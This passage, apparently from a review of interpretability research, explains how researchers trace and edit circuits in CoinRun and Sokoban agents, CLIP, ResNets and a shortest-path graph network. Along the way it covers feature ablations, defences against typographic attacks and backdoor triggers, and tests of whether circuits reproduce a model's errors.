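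The researchers did find features responding to things that weren't there, by searching for steps that turned out unusually well or badly compared with the network's value estimate. In one frame, the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent. In another, the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent. Each error lasted a single step and had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

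The explanation of the false buzzsaw is less certain than that of an ordinary frame. Most features in that frame had both large positive and large negative attributions, and a significant part of the total attribution lay outside the named features. Hilton and colleagues found this pattern in other unusual frames and had no good explanation for it. This is a problem for diagnosis because unusual frames are often the ones that need explaining.

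### Making the agent blind to one object

To test the names, the researchers removed features from the network's weights. If v is the pattern for a feature across the 32 channels, they multiplied the next layer's kernels by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I leaves a list of numbers unchanged and the second term takes out the part that lies along v. With two channels, v = (1, 1) and an output of (3, 1), the part along v is (2, 2), so the next layer receives (1, −1). With v = (1, 0), it receives (0, 1), which is the same as setting the first channel to zero. Since most patterns were close to a single channel, the edit was approximately a permanent ablation of one channel.

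Hilton and colleagues made one network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. They ran each on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit. For comparison, they also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
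| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the number of buzzsaw failures from 37 to 1,276 and left the other kinds roughly unchanged. Removing the left-moving enemy feature raised failures from left-moving enemies about 29-fold and had no effect on buzzsaw failures. Each edit acts as a control for the other. If removing any important channel made the agent play worse in general, both kinds of failure should have risen after each edit.

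Failures from right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97 after the enemy edit, so the researchers' claim of no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities isn't quite right for that edit. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction, so some of the enemies counted as right-moving may have been moving left when the agent met them. The feature may also help detect enemies in general. Running the edited network on levels where enemies never turn would distinguish these explanations.

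In the last row of the table, an agent that can't see buzzsaws at all fails 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, so removing the feature produced only about 40 per cent of that effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 per cent before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, and anyone who wanted to change how it treats them would have to find those too.

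### Why the prediction is stronger evidence

A frame from a lost episode contains many objects, and the researcher already knows how the episode ended, so with some effort they can usually find a feature whose activity fits the outcome. The three published failures were also selected from a larger number, and those that made no sense were less likely to be included.

The edits test the feature names more severely than explanations of past failures do. If the name "buzzsaw" is right, the edit should increase one kind of failure and leave the others unchanged. The name would have been contradicted if no failure count had changed, if all had risen together, or if the wrong one had risen. Suppose the observed result had a 90 per cent chance if the name was right and a 5 per cent chance if it was wrong. Observing it then multiplies the odds in favour of the name by 18. A story about a past failure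 leaves the odds unchanged if a researcher could have found an equally convincing one whether or not the name was right.

The successful prediction supports the feature labels but not the explanations of the three lost episodes. To test the hidden-buzzsaw explanation, one could restart the game just before the jump with the enemy removed, see whether the agent lands safely, and repeat this for many similar episodes, sampling the agent's actions several times in each. The edits also only made the agent worse, and Hilton and colleagues left open whether editing could improve such a network.

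### Fewer training levels, fewer readable features

These results depended on the random levels. When the researchers trained a network on only 100 fixed levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers then varied the number of training levels, training two networks for each number, and two researchers rated eight features in each network. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows averages over the two networks, and the ratings are also averaged over the two researchers.

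| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99% | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | over 99% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | over 99% | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 99% | 84% |

The ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75 per cent. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and consider their diversity hypothesis highly unproven. The hypothesis is that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of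 abstraction.

If it is right, this kind of diagnosis works worst where people need it most. The network trained on 100 levels fails more than a third of new ones, but few of its features have a meaning that could help explain why, while the network with readable features hardly ever fails. Performance on the training levels is almost perfect throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem, but a lack of readable features might.

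CoinRun varies the layout of its levels, but that doesn't make up for its few visual patterns or the coin's fixed position. The researchers suspect that the network recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels, which would explain why a curved background shape could pass for a coin. When later researchers moved the coin, agents that had trained with it at the end of the level ran past it to the end. A readable coin feature is therefore not enough to show that an agent is pursuing coins.

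### A planning circuit in Sokoban

More recent work has traced a Sokoban-playing agent's computation through its individual kernels. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The agent uses a design called DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), which runs three convolutional layers with memory three times before every move. It learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what each move does.

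Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal state. A probe could predict from the 32 numbers stored at one square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions across all squares form a plan. The researchers then changed the plan by adding the probes' weights to the network's state. In 200 levels where the agent normally took a short route, this made it walk a longer one in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. It also made the agent push a box the longer way in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Probes with random weights succeeded in at most 34 per cent of cases.

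Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, found that probes were unnecessary, because single channels already hold the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a square is active if the agent is going to push a box down from it. They assigned 59 of the network's 96 channels to such paths and worked out how the kernels build them:

1. The first layers start short path segments at the boxes and the targets.
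2. Extension kernels copy activity from each square to the next one along the path, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels allow turns.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two directions compete at a square, negative weights between their channels let the stronger one suppress the weaker.

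Several interventions support this account. Deleting the long-term memory in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Deleting it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent, and deleting it in 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. In a level with two equally good routes, setting the kernels between the competing directions to zero left both routes active. When the researchers made the negative activity at a wall positive, the network planned a path through the wall. In a wider test on cases from 512 levels, this change stopped the plan from being erased in 85 per cent of cases in channels for moves further in the future, but in only 49 per cent in channels for the next few moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in those channels.

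They also predicted a specific mistake. On their account, the network doesn't measure path length, and usually finds the shorter path only because that path connects first. They set the network's starting state so that a 13-square path and a 7-square path each had two squares left to fill in, and the network chose the longer one. They tested this on only one constructed level, but the result is hard to explain if the network compares lengths.

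### Which Sokoban errors the circuit explains

Some errors happen because the agent moves before its plan is complete. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and loses the level. If the agent makes this mistake because its backward search hasn't reached the entrance, it should need more computation for longer corridors. They gave the agent "thinking steps", in which the network runs but the agent stays still. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

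In a related set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without thinking steps. Writing the missing part of the plan into the network's state let it solve some of them, still without thinking steps. This is better evidence about the cause of the failures than making a working agent fail, because restoring one missing element removes an existing error. The researchers had to supply the right move for each level, so the method doesn't repair the model.

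The agent also acts too hastily on ordinary levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which looks like a fault because every move reduces its reward. Six thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of these early circles, which suggests that most of them give the network time to plan. Simply suppressing the circling might therefore make the agent fail more levels.

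The agent fails on large levels for a different reason. It was trained on 10-by-10 grids, and the researchers had to replace its final layers with a simpler readout to run it on larger ones. In zigzag corridors, it succeeded on grids up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it had. The later circuit analysis showed that path activity fades as it spreads. If each extension kept 80 per cent of the activity, about 11 per cent would be left after ten squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the rate to 96 per cent and leave about 66 per cent after ten squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise the rate to 112 per cent, so the activity would grow.

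The real network is more complicated, but it behaved similarly. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the network's state by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of another level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on that 40-by-40 level and activity elsewhere became chaotic. The diagnosis led to a weight change that removed errors, which was not attempted with the CoinRun edits. The evidence is a set of solved examples, with no proof that the change works on all levels of a given size. The drop in performance on ordinary levels is a separate question.

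Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but their account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also make it choose a different route for reasons unrelated to the best solution. Part of the cause may be the 21 channels that the researchers couldn't label, some of which seem to matter on harder levels.

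## Image classifiers: from a wrong label to the filters behind it

If someone tapes a note reading "iPod" to an apple, the image model CLIP may label the apple an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It is convenient to study because anyone can cause the error by adding a word to a photograph, then compare the result with the original photograph. The CoinRun agent's failures were harder to study because they were rare and each had its own circumstances.

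OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another turns a text into a list of the same length, and training makes the lists of matching pairs similar. To classify a photograph, a user writes a short text for each possible label. CLIP multiplies the picture's list by each text's list, entry by entry, adds up the products and picks the text with the highest total. Suppose "apple" has the list (1, 0) and "iPod" has (0, 1). A photograph of an apple gives (2, 1), so "apple" scores 2, "iPod" scores 1, and CLIP picks "apple". If a note reading "iPod" is stuck to the apple and adds (0, 2), the picture's list becomes (2, 3) and CLIP picks "iPod". The score for "apple" is still 2 in this example, so removing what the note added would restore the right label.

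### Linking filters from layer to layer

To find the filters that respond to the word, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, used a method they call cross-layer attribution. A researcher supplies a few images of a concept, and the method scores every pair of filters in neighbouring layers:

score(m, n) = |a_m| × ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

a_m is the earlier filter's output, ‖a_n‖ is the size of the later filter's output, and the last term is how fast that size changes as a_m changes. The method averages the scores over the images. A filter can be very active on images of the concept and still be left out, because its output may have little effect on the later filter. For example, a filter that outputs 10 but changes the size of the later filter's output by only 0.1 per unit of its own output scores 1, while one that outputs 4 and changes it by 1 per unit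 scores 4.

The researcher also fixes the number of filters per layer, k. The method starts with the k filters in the first layer that have the highest total scores. In each later layer, it picks the k filters with the strongest connections from those already chosen. It then goes back and forth through the layers, reselecting each layer's filters by their connections to the chosen filters in adjacent layers, until the selection stops changing. Rajaram and colleagues regard the fixed number per layer as the main limitation, since a real circuit may need many filters in one layer and few in the next.

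Given 100 photographs of cars and with k set to 5, the method found all four filters of the InceptionV1 car circuit that Olah and colleagues had identified by hand, along with several more that respond to cars. Rajaram and colleagues then made a dataset called CatFish to test the method on a network whose concepts they knew in advance. Each image shows two small photographs on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and the correct label is the combination of the two. They trained InceptionV1 further on 20 such combinations, then searched for a circuit for each individual concept.

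They tested these circuits by cutting the connections between the first two layers. They set the circuit's filters in the first layer to zero, recomputed the second, and restored the ordinary values of all second-layer filters outside the circuit. Accuracy fell on pairs that included the concept and rose slightly on the others. Cutting filters chosen only for strong activity had a smaller effect. Cutting random filters or filters chosen for their large weights had almost no effect. The hand analysis had used large weights to find the parts of the car detector. When the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every label that included a loafer.

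### Removing the text circuit from CLIP

Rajaram and colleagues studied typographic attacks by having CLIP classify traffic lights as red or green. They searched for a text circuit using 50 images that included photographs with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" printed over them. They then removed the circuit's connections from CLIP's third layer, which made up 6 per cent of that layer's connections, and tested the model on pictures of traffic lights with the opposite colour written on them. The edited model labelled 87 per cent correctly, compared with 3 per cent for the original.

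Since there were only two possible answers, a model that ignored both the word and the light would be right about half the time. The edited CLIP must therefore have been using the colour of the light, which the word had previously overridden. But Rajaram and colleagues tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes, so the 87 per cent may partly reflect picking the best setting. They describe the edit as minimally destructive but don't report CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs after it, so we don't know how much accuracy was lost there, if any. Removing text filters could plausibly make CLIP worse at recognising things like road signs and book covers.

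The improvement also supports only the choice of filters in the last layer the researchers edited, and doesn't test the connections that lead to those filters. In the published procedure, every filter outside the circuit keeps its value from an ordinary run, even if the word affected that value. The rest of CLIP therefore receives the same values as if the researchers had zeroed only the circuit's filters in that last layer.

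### Estimating the effect of every filter

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, don't trace connections at all. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates random sets of components many times and learns to predict the result. In a convolutional network each component is a filter, and ablating it means setting its weights to zero. The output they predict is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the label is right. For each image, they fit

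predicted margin = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N

where s_i is 1 if filter i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The fit chooses the numbers b and w_i that minimise the squared prediction errors, and w_i is then the estimated contribution of filter i to the margin on that image.

Suppose the label of the apple with the note depends on four filters, one for round shapes, one for stalks and two for letters. The round filter adds 2 to the margin and the stalk filter adds 1, but the margin drops by 4 if at least one letter filter is working. The intact network has a margin of 3 − 4 = −1, so its label is wrong. Ablating only one letter filter leaves the margin at −1, because the other still lowers it by 4. Testing the filters one at a time would therefore suggest that neither letter filter matters.

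COAR also tests the filters in combination. Four filters give only 16 combinations, and if we try them all, each filter's weight is the average margin with that filter intact minus the average margin with it ablated.

| Filter | Average margin, filter intact | Average margin, filter ablated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round shapes | −0.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| Stalks | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Letters, first filter | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
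| Letters, second filter | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

The constant b is −1. The two negative weights identify the letter filters, and the fitted sum correctly predicts that ablating both will raise the margin by 4, from −1 to 3. It also predicts that ablating just one will raise the margin by 2, which is wrong because a sum can't represent two filters that back each other up.

Duplicated filters are easier to miss in a real network. Shah and colleagues ablated 5 per cent of the filters at a time in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. At that rate, both letter filters would be off together in about one run in 400, and the weight of each would shrink from −2 to about −0.2. Ablating more filters at once would make such pairs easier to detect, but would also move the network further from its normal operation.

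Shah and colleagues ran the ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters, 100,000 times, each time ablating a random set of filters. They then predicted the margins for new random sets. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by ablating one filter at a time. For a smaller ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.74. These correlations are good for a simple sum, but 0.65 still leaves more than half of the variation in the margin unexplained.

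### Edits and their side effects

To turn these weights into an edit, Shah and colleagues compare a few target images, where the model fails, with a few reference images, where its behaviour should stay the same. Each filter gets the score

τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ²_T/n_T + σ²_R/n_R)

where μ is the filter's average weight on the target or reference images, σ² is the variance of the weight, and n is the number of images. If a letter filter averages −2 on ten attacked images and 0 on ten clean ones, with a variance of 0.2 in both groups, its score is −2/0.2 = −10. A filter that averages −2 in both groups scores 0. The edit sets the filters with the most negative scores to zero, without retraining.

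| Failure | Network | Components ablated | Accuracy on failing cases | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mislabelled photograph | ResNet-50 | 3 of 22,720 in one example | corrected | median accuracy drop of about 0.2% over many such edits |
| Waterbirds on land | ResNet-50 | 210 | 64% to 83% | no loss in average accuracy |
| Blond men (CelebA) | ResNet-50 | 26 | 47% to 85% | 5% drop in overall accuracy |
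| Images with a planted trigger | ResNet-18 | 25 | 37% to 84% | change of no more than 1% |
| Objects with a word added | CLIP (transformer) | 300 | 51% to 89% | no loss on clean images |

In the single-photograph example, the network had labelled a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Shah and colleagues could correct every mistake in the ImageNet validation set in this way, with a separate edit for each. The set contains 50,000 photographs, so the median accuracy drop of 0.2 per cent means about 100 additional errors for each mistake corrected. The pen edit had its largest effects, good and bad, on other images of pen-like objects. Editing the network to correct one picture is therefore a poor way to repair a failure mode, though it can help to show which filters are involved.

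The next two edits try to improve accuracy on groups of images that a model often misclassifies. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds, the network does poorly on waterbirds on land, which are rare in the training images. The edit used ten images from this group and ten from the others, and it improved accuracy about as much as some methods that train the network against the bias. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the edit nearly doubled accuracy on blond men and raised the average over groups from 84 to 90 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 96 to about 91 per cent. Whether this is a good repair depends on how much weight one gives to a small group. In both cases, the researchers chose how many filters to ablate by checking the worst group's accuracy on labelled validation images, so they had to know which group the model was failing on.

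The planted trigger is a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker adds to training images so that it later controls the label. Shah and colleagues put a small blue square on half of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. The network they trained was 89 per cent accurate on ordinary test images but only 37 per cent accurate once they added the square. Using ten pairs of images, with and without the square, COAR identified 25 filters whose removal raised accuracy on images with the square to 84 per cent. A few filters therefore account for most of the trigger's effect. Because the researchers supplied examples of the trigger, the experiment doesn't show whether COAR could discover a backdoor nobody suspects.

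Shah and colleagues tested the typographic attack on a transformer version of CLIP, which labelled photographs of household objects with 95 per cent accuracy when no text was present. They chose which components to edit using 15 pairs of images with and without words added by computer. The edit also raised accuracy on photographs with real written notes from 54 to 86 per cent, which suggests that it removed a general sensitivity to text rather than a response to one style of lettering. They also measured accuracy on clean images, which was not done in the traffic-light experiment, and found no loss.

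COAR lists influential components but doesn't explain how they work together. Shah and colleagues point out that the weight it gives a component can also partly reflect the unusual states that ablation causes in later layers. They also cite Hase and colleagues, who found that knowing where a language model stores a fact doesn't necessarily help in changing it. The five edits are evidence that locating components can help, at least in image classifiers. But all five only delete components, and Shah and colleagues expect finer changes to work better.

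### One circuit for each concept in a picture

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, return to connections between filters. Their method gives many circuits for a single image, one for each concept the network detects in it, whereas Rajaram's gives one circuit for a set of images. For a photograph of a scoreboard, their method produced 17 circuits, including separate ones for the sky, flags and a clock. This could help with an unexplained error, since the researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand which concept is responsible.

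The method starts from filters whose response to the image ranks in the top 1 per cent of their responses across the dataset. It then extends each circuit forwards through the layers, using two scores. The first measures how much each filter in the next layer depends on the source filter, based on how far its response falls when the source is set to zero. If three filters change from 5 to 2, from 4 to 3 and from 1 to 2, the falls are 3, 1 and 0, since a rise counts as 0. Dividing by their sum gives scores of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The second score measures shared meaning by the fraction of the source's most activating images that are also among the target's. If the two filters share six of their top ten images, the score is 0.6. The method keeps a connection only if it exceeds a threshold on both scores.

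The second score filters out dependencies that make no sense to a person. This makes the circuits easier to read, but it can also hide a cause of error, since a mistake may arise because a filter for one thing drives a filter for something unrelated. The first score has a similar gap because it counts increases as zero. In the example, the third filter's activation rose when the source was off, which means the source was suppressing it, but the method ignores this connection. Suppression was essential in the curve circuits, and it could also be how a written word lowers the score of the object it is attached to.

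Across 100 ImageNet photographs, setting all the filters in the circuits to zero reduced ResNet-50's average class score from 17.17 to 6.41. Zeroing the same number of random filters reduced it only to 15.66, and zeroing the same number from outside the circuits reduced it to 16.12. This shows that the circuits' filters are necessary for the model's scores on these images. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as evidence of faithfulness, but they did not run the circuits alone, so it does not show that the filters are sufficient. In a separate test, they removed or added connections in order of importance. Rajaram's older method produced slightly steeper curves, which suggests that it ranks individual connections at least as well as theirs.

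Kwon and colleagues also examined a real mistake, in which ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They extracted the circuits for this image from the network's last block, then zeroed or doubled each circuit's activity and recorded the score for "schipperke". Zeroing raised the score most for a circuit related to soccer balls, and doubling raised it most for one related to schipperkes and black objects. These results fit the idea that ball features outweighed dog features. But one image isn't enough to identify a failure mode, and a higher score for the right class doesn't necessarily change the label.

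### Typographic circuits in a vision transformer

Žukowska adapted the ACDC algorithm to vision transformers as Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which can trace connections across many layers. The residual stream lets Vi-CD cut the direct connection from an early attention head to a much later component. This subtracts one term from the later component's input and leaves everything else the early head does intact. If a head sends information about shape to one component and about letters to another, a researcher can cut the second connection and keep the first, whereas ablating the whole head would remove both.

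Vi-CD tests connections one by one instead of estimating their importance from gradients. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it kept fewer than 10 per cent of the connections and preserved nearly all the accuracy on a class. The best gradient-based alternative needed roughly ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Vi-CD takes more computing time, however, because it has to patch every connection at least once.

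To find the circuit behind a typographic attack, Žukowska reversed the usual roles of the images. The circuit had to preserve the model's behaviour on the picture with the word, while the picture without it supplied the replacement values. This produces a circuit for the error itself. For each component j in the circuit, Žukowska averaged the difference between its outputs with and without text to get a direction v, then changed its output h to

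h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If v = (1, 0) and α = 1, an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while (−3, 4) stays the same because its component along v, the text direction, is negative. This edit resembles the CoinRun one but acts only when the text feature is present, so it should disturb clean images less.

Žukowska tested the method on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with the strength set high enough to cut the attack's success by 90 per cent. The attack succeeded when the model chose the written word as its label.

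| Placement of the text | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% to 2.8% | 34.7% to 50.0% | 57.0% to 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% to 1.6% | 34.7% to 49.1% | 57.1% to 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% to 3.1% | 34.4% to 45.0% | 57.1% to 49.9% |

After the edit, the model almost never gave the wrong label the attacker wanted, but it didn't always give the right one. Defending against text along the border also reduced accuracy on clean images by about 7 percentage points. The averages cover words that Žukowska selected because they made effective attacks. In preliminary tests, many small copies of "orange" fooled the model 84 per cent of the time, while "projectile" never did.

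Editing equally many connections from outside the circuit didn't have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered. However, the defence may not have needed a circuit made of connections, since the formula changes the outputs of whole components. Comparing it with a circuit made of whole components would settle this. Repeated searches for the same class circuit also found different connections, with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 (the number shared divided by the number found in either search), so the circuit is one of several that the search could have found.

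Other researchers have located the text mechanism in attention heads. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read typographic information from each layer of CLIP models of several sizes. In every model, this information appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. *Dyslexify* defends against the attack by ablating a set of attention heads that add the information. Žukowska, however, found that editing only early layers could stop the attack. The two results are compatible if early layers pass on the shapes of letters and later ones combine them into a word that a simple classifier can read. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that selecting heads by their attention weights, as *Dyslexify* does, becomes noisier in deeper models. It proposes selecting them by their causal effect, without labelled data.

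### Do circuits reproduce a model's mistakes?

Typographic circuits are unusual because researchers look for them in images the model gets wrong. For the class circuits in Vi-CD, by contrast, Žukowska used 128 photographs per class and kept only those the model labelled correctly. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that circuits that pass the usual faithfulness tests often fail to account for the model's errors.

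Their test separates the inputs that the full model gets right from those it gets wrong. For each group, they run the circuit with the rest of the model ablated and count how often its answer matches the full model's. When the full model is wrong, the circuit must give the same wrong answer to count as a match. One task uses sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bone to", which should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 884 of 100,000 such prompts.

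Zhang and colleagues tested a circuit found by hand and others found by three automatic methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with average values. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. Random guessing between the two names would match half the errors. The hand-found circuit matched 15.2 per cent, so it gave the right answer on most of the prompts the model got wrong. This problem would be hard to see in the overall agreement rate, which would still be nearly 99 per cent for this circuit because errors are so rare.

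The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections reproduced only 54.4 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 80.3 per cent of the correct ones. Part of the gap arises because a small change in the scores can reverse many errors. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, some of the gaps on science questions shrank or disappeared. On the task with names, the gaps remained in every configuration.

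The failure isn't universal either. On a task of completing a computer program's documentation, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers, so it was about equally faithful to both, though not very faithful.

Giving errors more weight during the search helped only partly. In one experiment on the names task, it raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. Adding missing parts to the hand-found circuit worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence, and restored 63 of them. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. With random additions of similar structure, agreement on errors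 reached at most 41.3 per cent.

Some of the restored heads cause errors by carrying information about the object in the sentence, which interferes with the heads that normally stop the model from repeating the giver's name. When the researchers replaced the information from words such as "bone" with that from "snack", the circuit returned to the right answer on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit lacked the heads involved, so it couldn't have led to this explanation. The case study covers only one circuit in one small model, and about a quarter of the errors remain unexplained. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

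Their experiments use only language models. The image studies come close to this test in places but don't report the same comparison. Kwon and colleagues investigated one wrong label. Shah and colleagues checked their predictions of the margin across test images but didn't separate right labels from wrong ones. Rajaram and colleagues measured what happened when they removed a circuit, not whether the circuit alone would make the same mistakes.

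A comparable test on a convolutional network wouldn't require new data. ResNet-50 mislabels thousands of photographs in the ImageNet validation set, and a researcher could run a class circuit on them with the other filters ablated. Random guessing would almost never match the full network's wrong label, because there are 1,000 labels. Choosing replacement values for the ablated filters would be hard, since zeroing most filters at once can itself cause errors. Checking how often the circuit agrees with the full network on correctly labelled photographs with similar margins would help to separate errors caused by ablation from network errors the circuit fails to explain.

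## A graph network trained on shortest paths: circuits compared with a known algorithm

Textbook algorithms for shortest paths give the right answer for any graph, so a researcher can check a graph network's circuit against both the network it came from and the algorithm that supplied the training answers. Researchers can only compare an image classifier's circuit with the classifier itself, because nobody can write down the correct procedure for recognising a cat.

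### Two steps of Bellman-Ford

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest route from one node, the source, to every other node. Each node stores the shortest distance from the source found so far. At every step, each node adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the link between them, then keeps the smallest value among these sums and its current distance.

Suppose four nodes have links S–A of length 2, S–B of length 6, A–B of length 3 and B–C of length 1. The source S starts at 0 and the others start at 1,000, which stands for "not reached yet".

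| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one step | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1,000 |
| After two steps | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In the second step, B's value changes from 6 to 5 because the route through A is shorter. C gets 7 by adding 1 to B's old value of 6. The shortest route to C has length 6, but it uses three links, so the algorithm finds it only in the third step.

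One round of message passing can do the work of one step. Each message adds a neighbour's state to the length of the link, and the node takes the smallest message. If every node also has a link of length zero to itself, its old distance is among the messages. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, start from a tiny network of this kind:

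new state = ReLU(w · min[ReLU(p · state + q · length + b)] + c)

The minimum runs over the node's neighbours. Training has to find only five numbers, and the network performs an exact step if b and c are 0, w, p and q are positive, and wp = wq = 1. With p = q = 2 and w = 0.5, the messages that reach B in the second step are 12 from S, 12 from B itself, 10 from A and 2,002 from C. The smallest is 10, and multiplying it by w gives the correct distance of 5.

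Nerem and colleagues proved that low error on eight training graphs, each with only one or two links, guarantees that this network is approximately correct on other graphs. If its error is below ε/20 at every node of those eight graphs, then on any other graph its output lies between (1 − ε)d − ε and (1 + ε)d + ε, where d is the exact result. The only restriction is that the links' total length must be below the number that stands for "not reached yet".

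A larger network has more ways to fit the training graphs while computing something else. The main theorem therefore concerns a loss that also charges for complexity:

loss = average absolute error + η × (number of non-zero parameters)

An L-layer network whose message and update functions each have m layers needs at least mL + mK + K non-zero parameters to compute K steps of the algorithm exactly. The minimum is 10 when L, m and K are all 2. If a network's loss is within ε of the minimum on a suitable training set, and ε and η are small enough, every output is within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the right answer, where M is the number of nodes that count towards the training loss. This guarantee applies to the model itself, on graphs of any size.

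The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero parameters, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values. They report that the trained network met the theorem's condition. Its relative error on larger test graphs was 0.006, against 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. When they ran each two-step network three times in a row on graphs of 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

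### How MINAR scores a connection

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same design and tested whether automatic circuit discovery would recover the ten-parameter solution. The network has 18,240 single-weight connections between individual neurons. They adapted attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component.

Because every node uses the same weights, one neuron has as many outputs as the graph has nodes. MINAR keeps a single copy of each neuron and averages:

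score(i → j) = | average of (z′_i − z_i) × ∂L/∂z_j |

Here z_i is the first neuron's output at a node of the original graph, z′_i is its output at the same node of a corrupted graph, z_j is the second neuron's output, and L measures the difference between the network's answers on the two graphs. The score is an average over all nodes and then over all pairs of graphs. If the first neuron's output changes by −1, −4 and 0 at three nodes, and the gradients there are −2, −1 and 4, the products are 2, 4 and 0, and the score is their average, 2.

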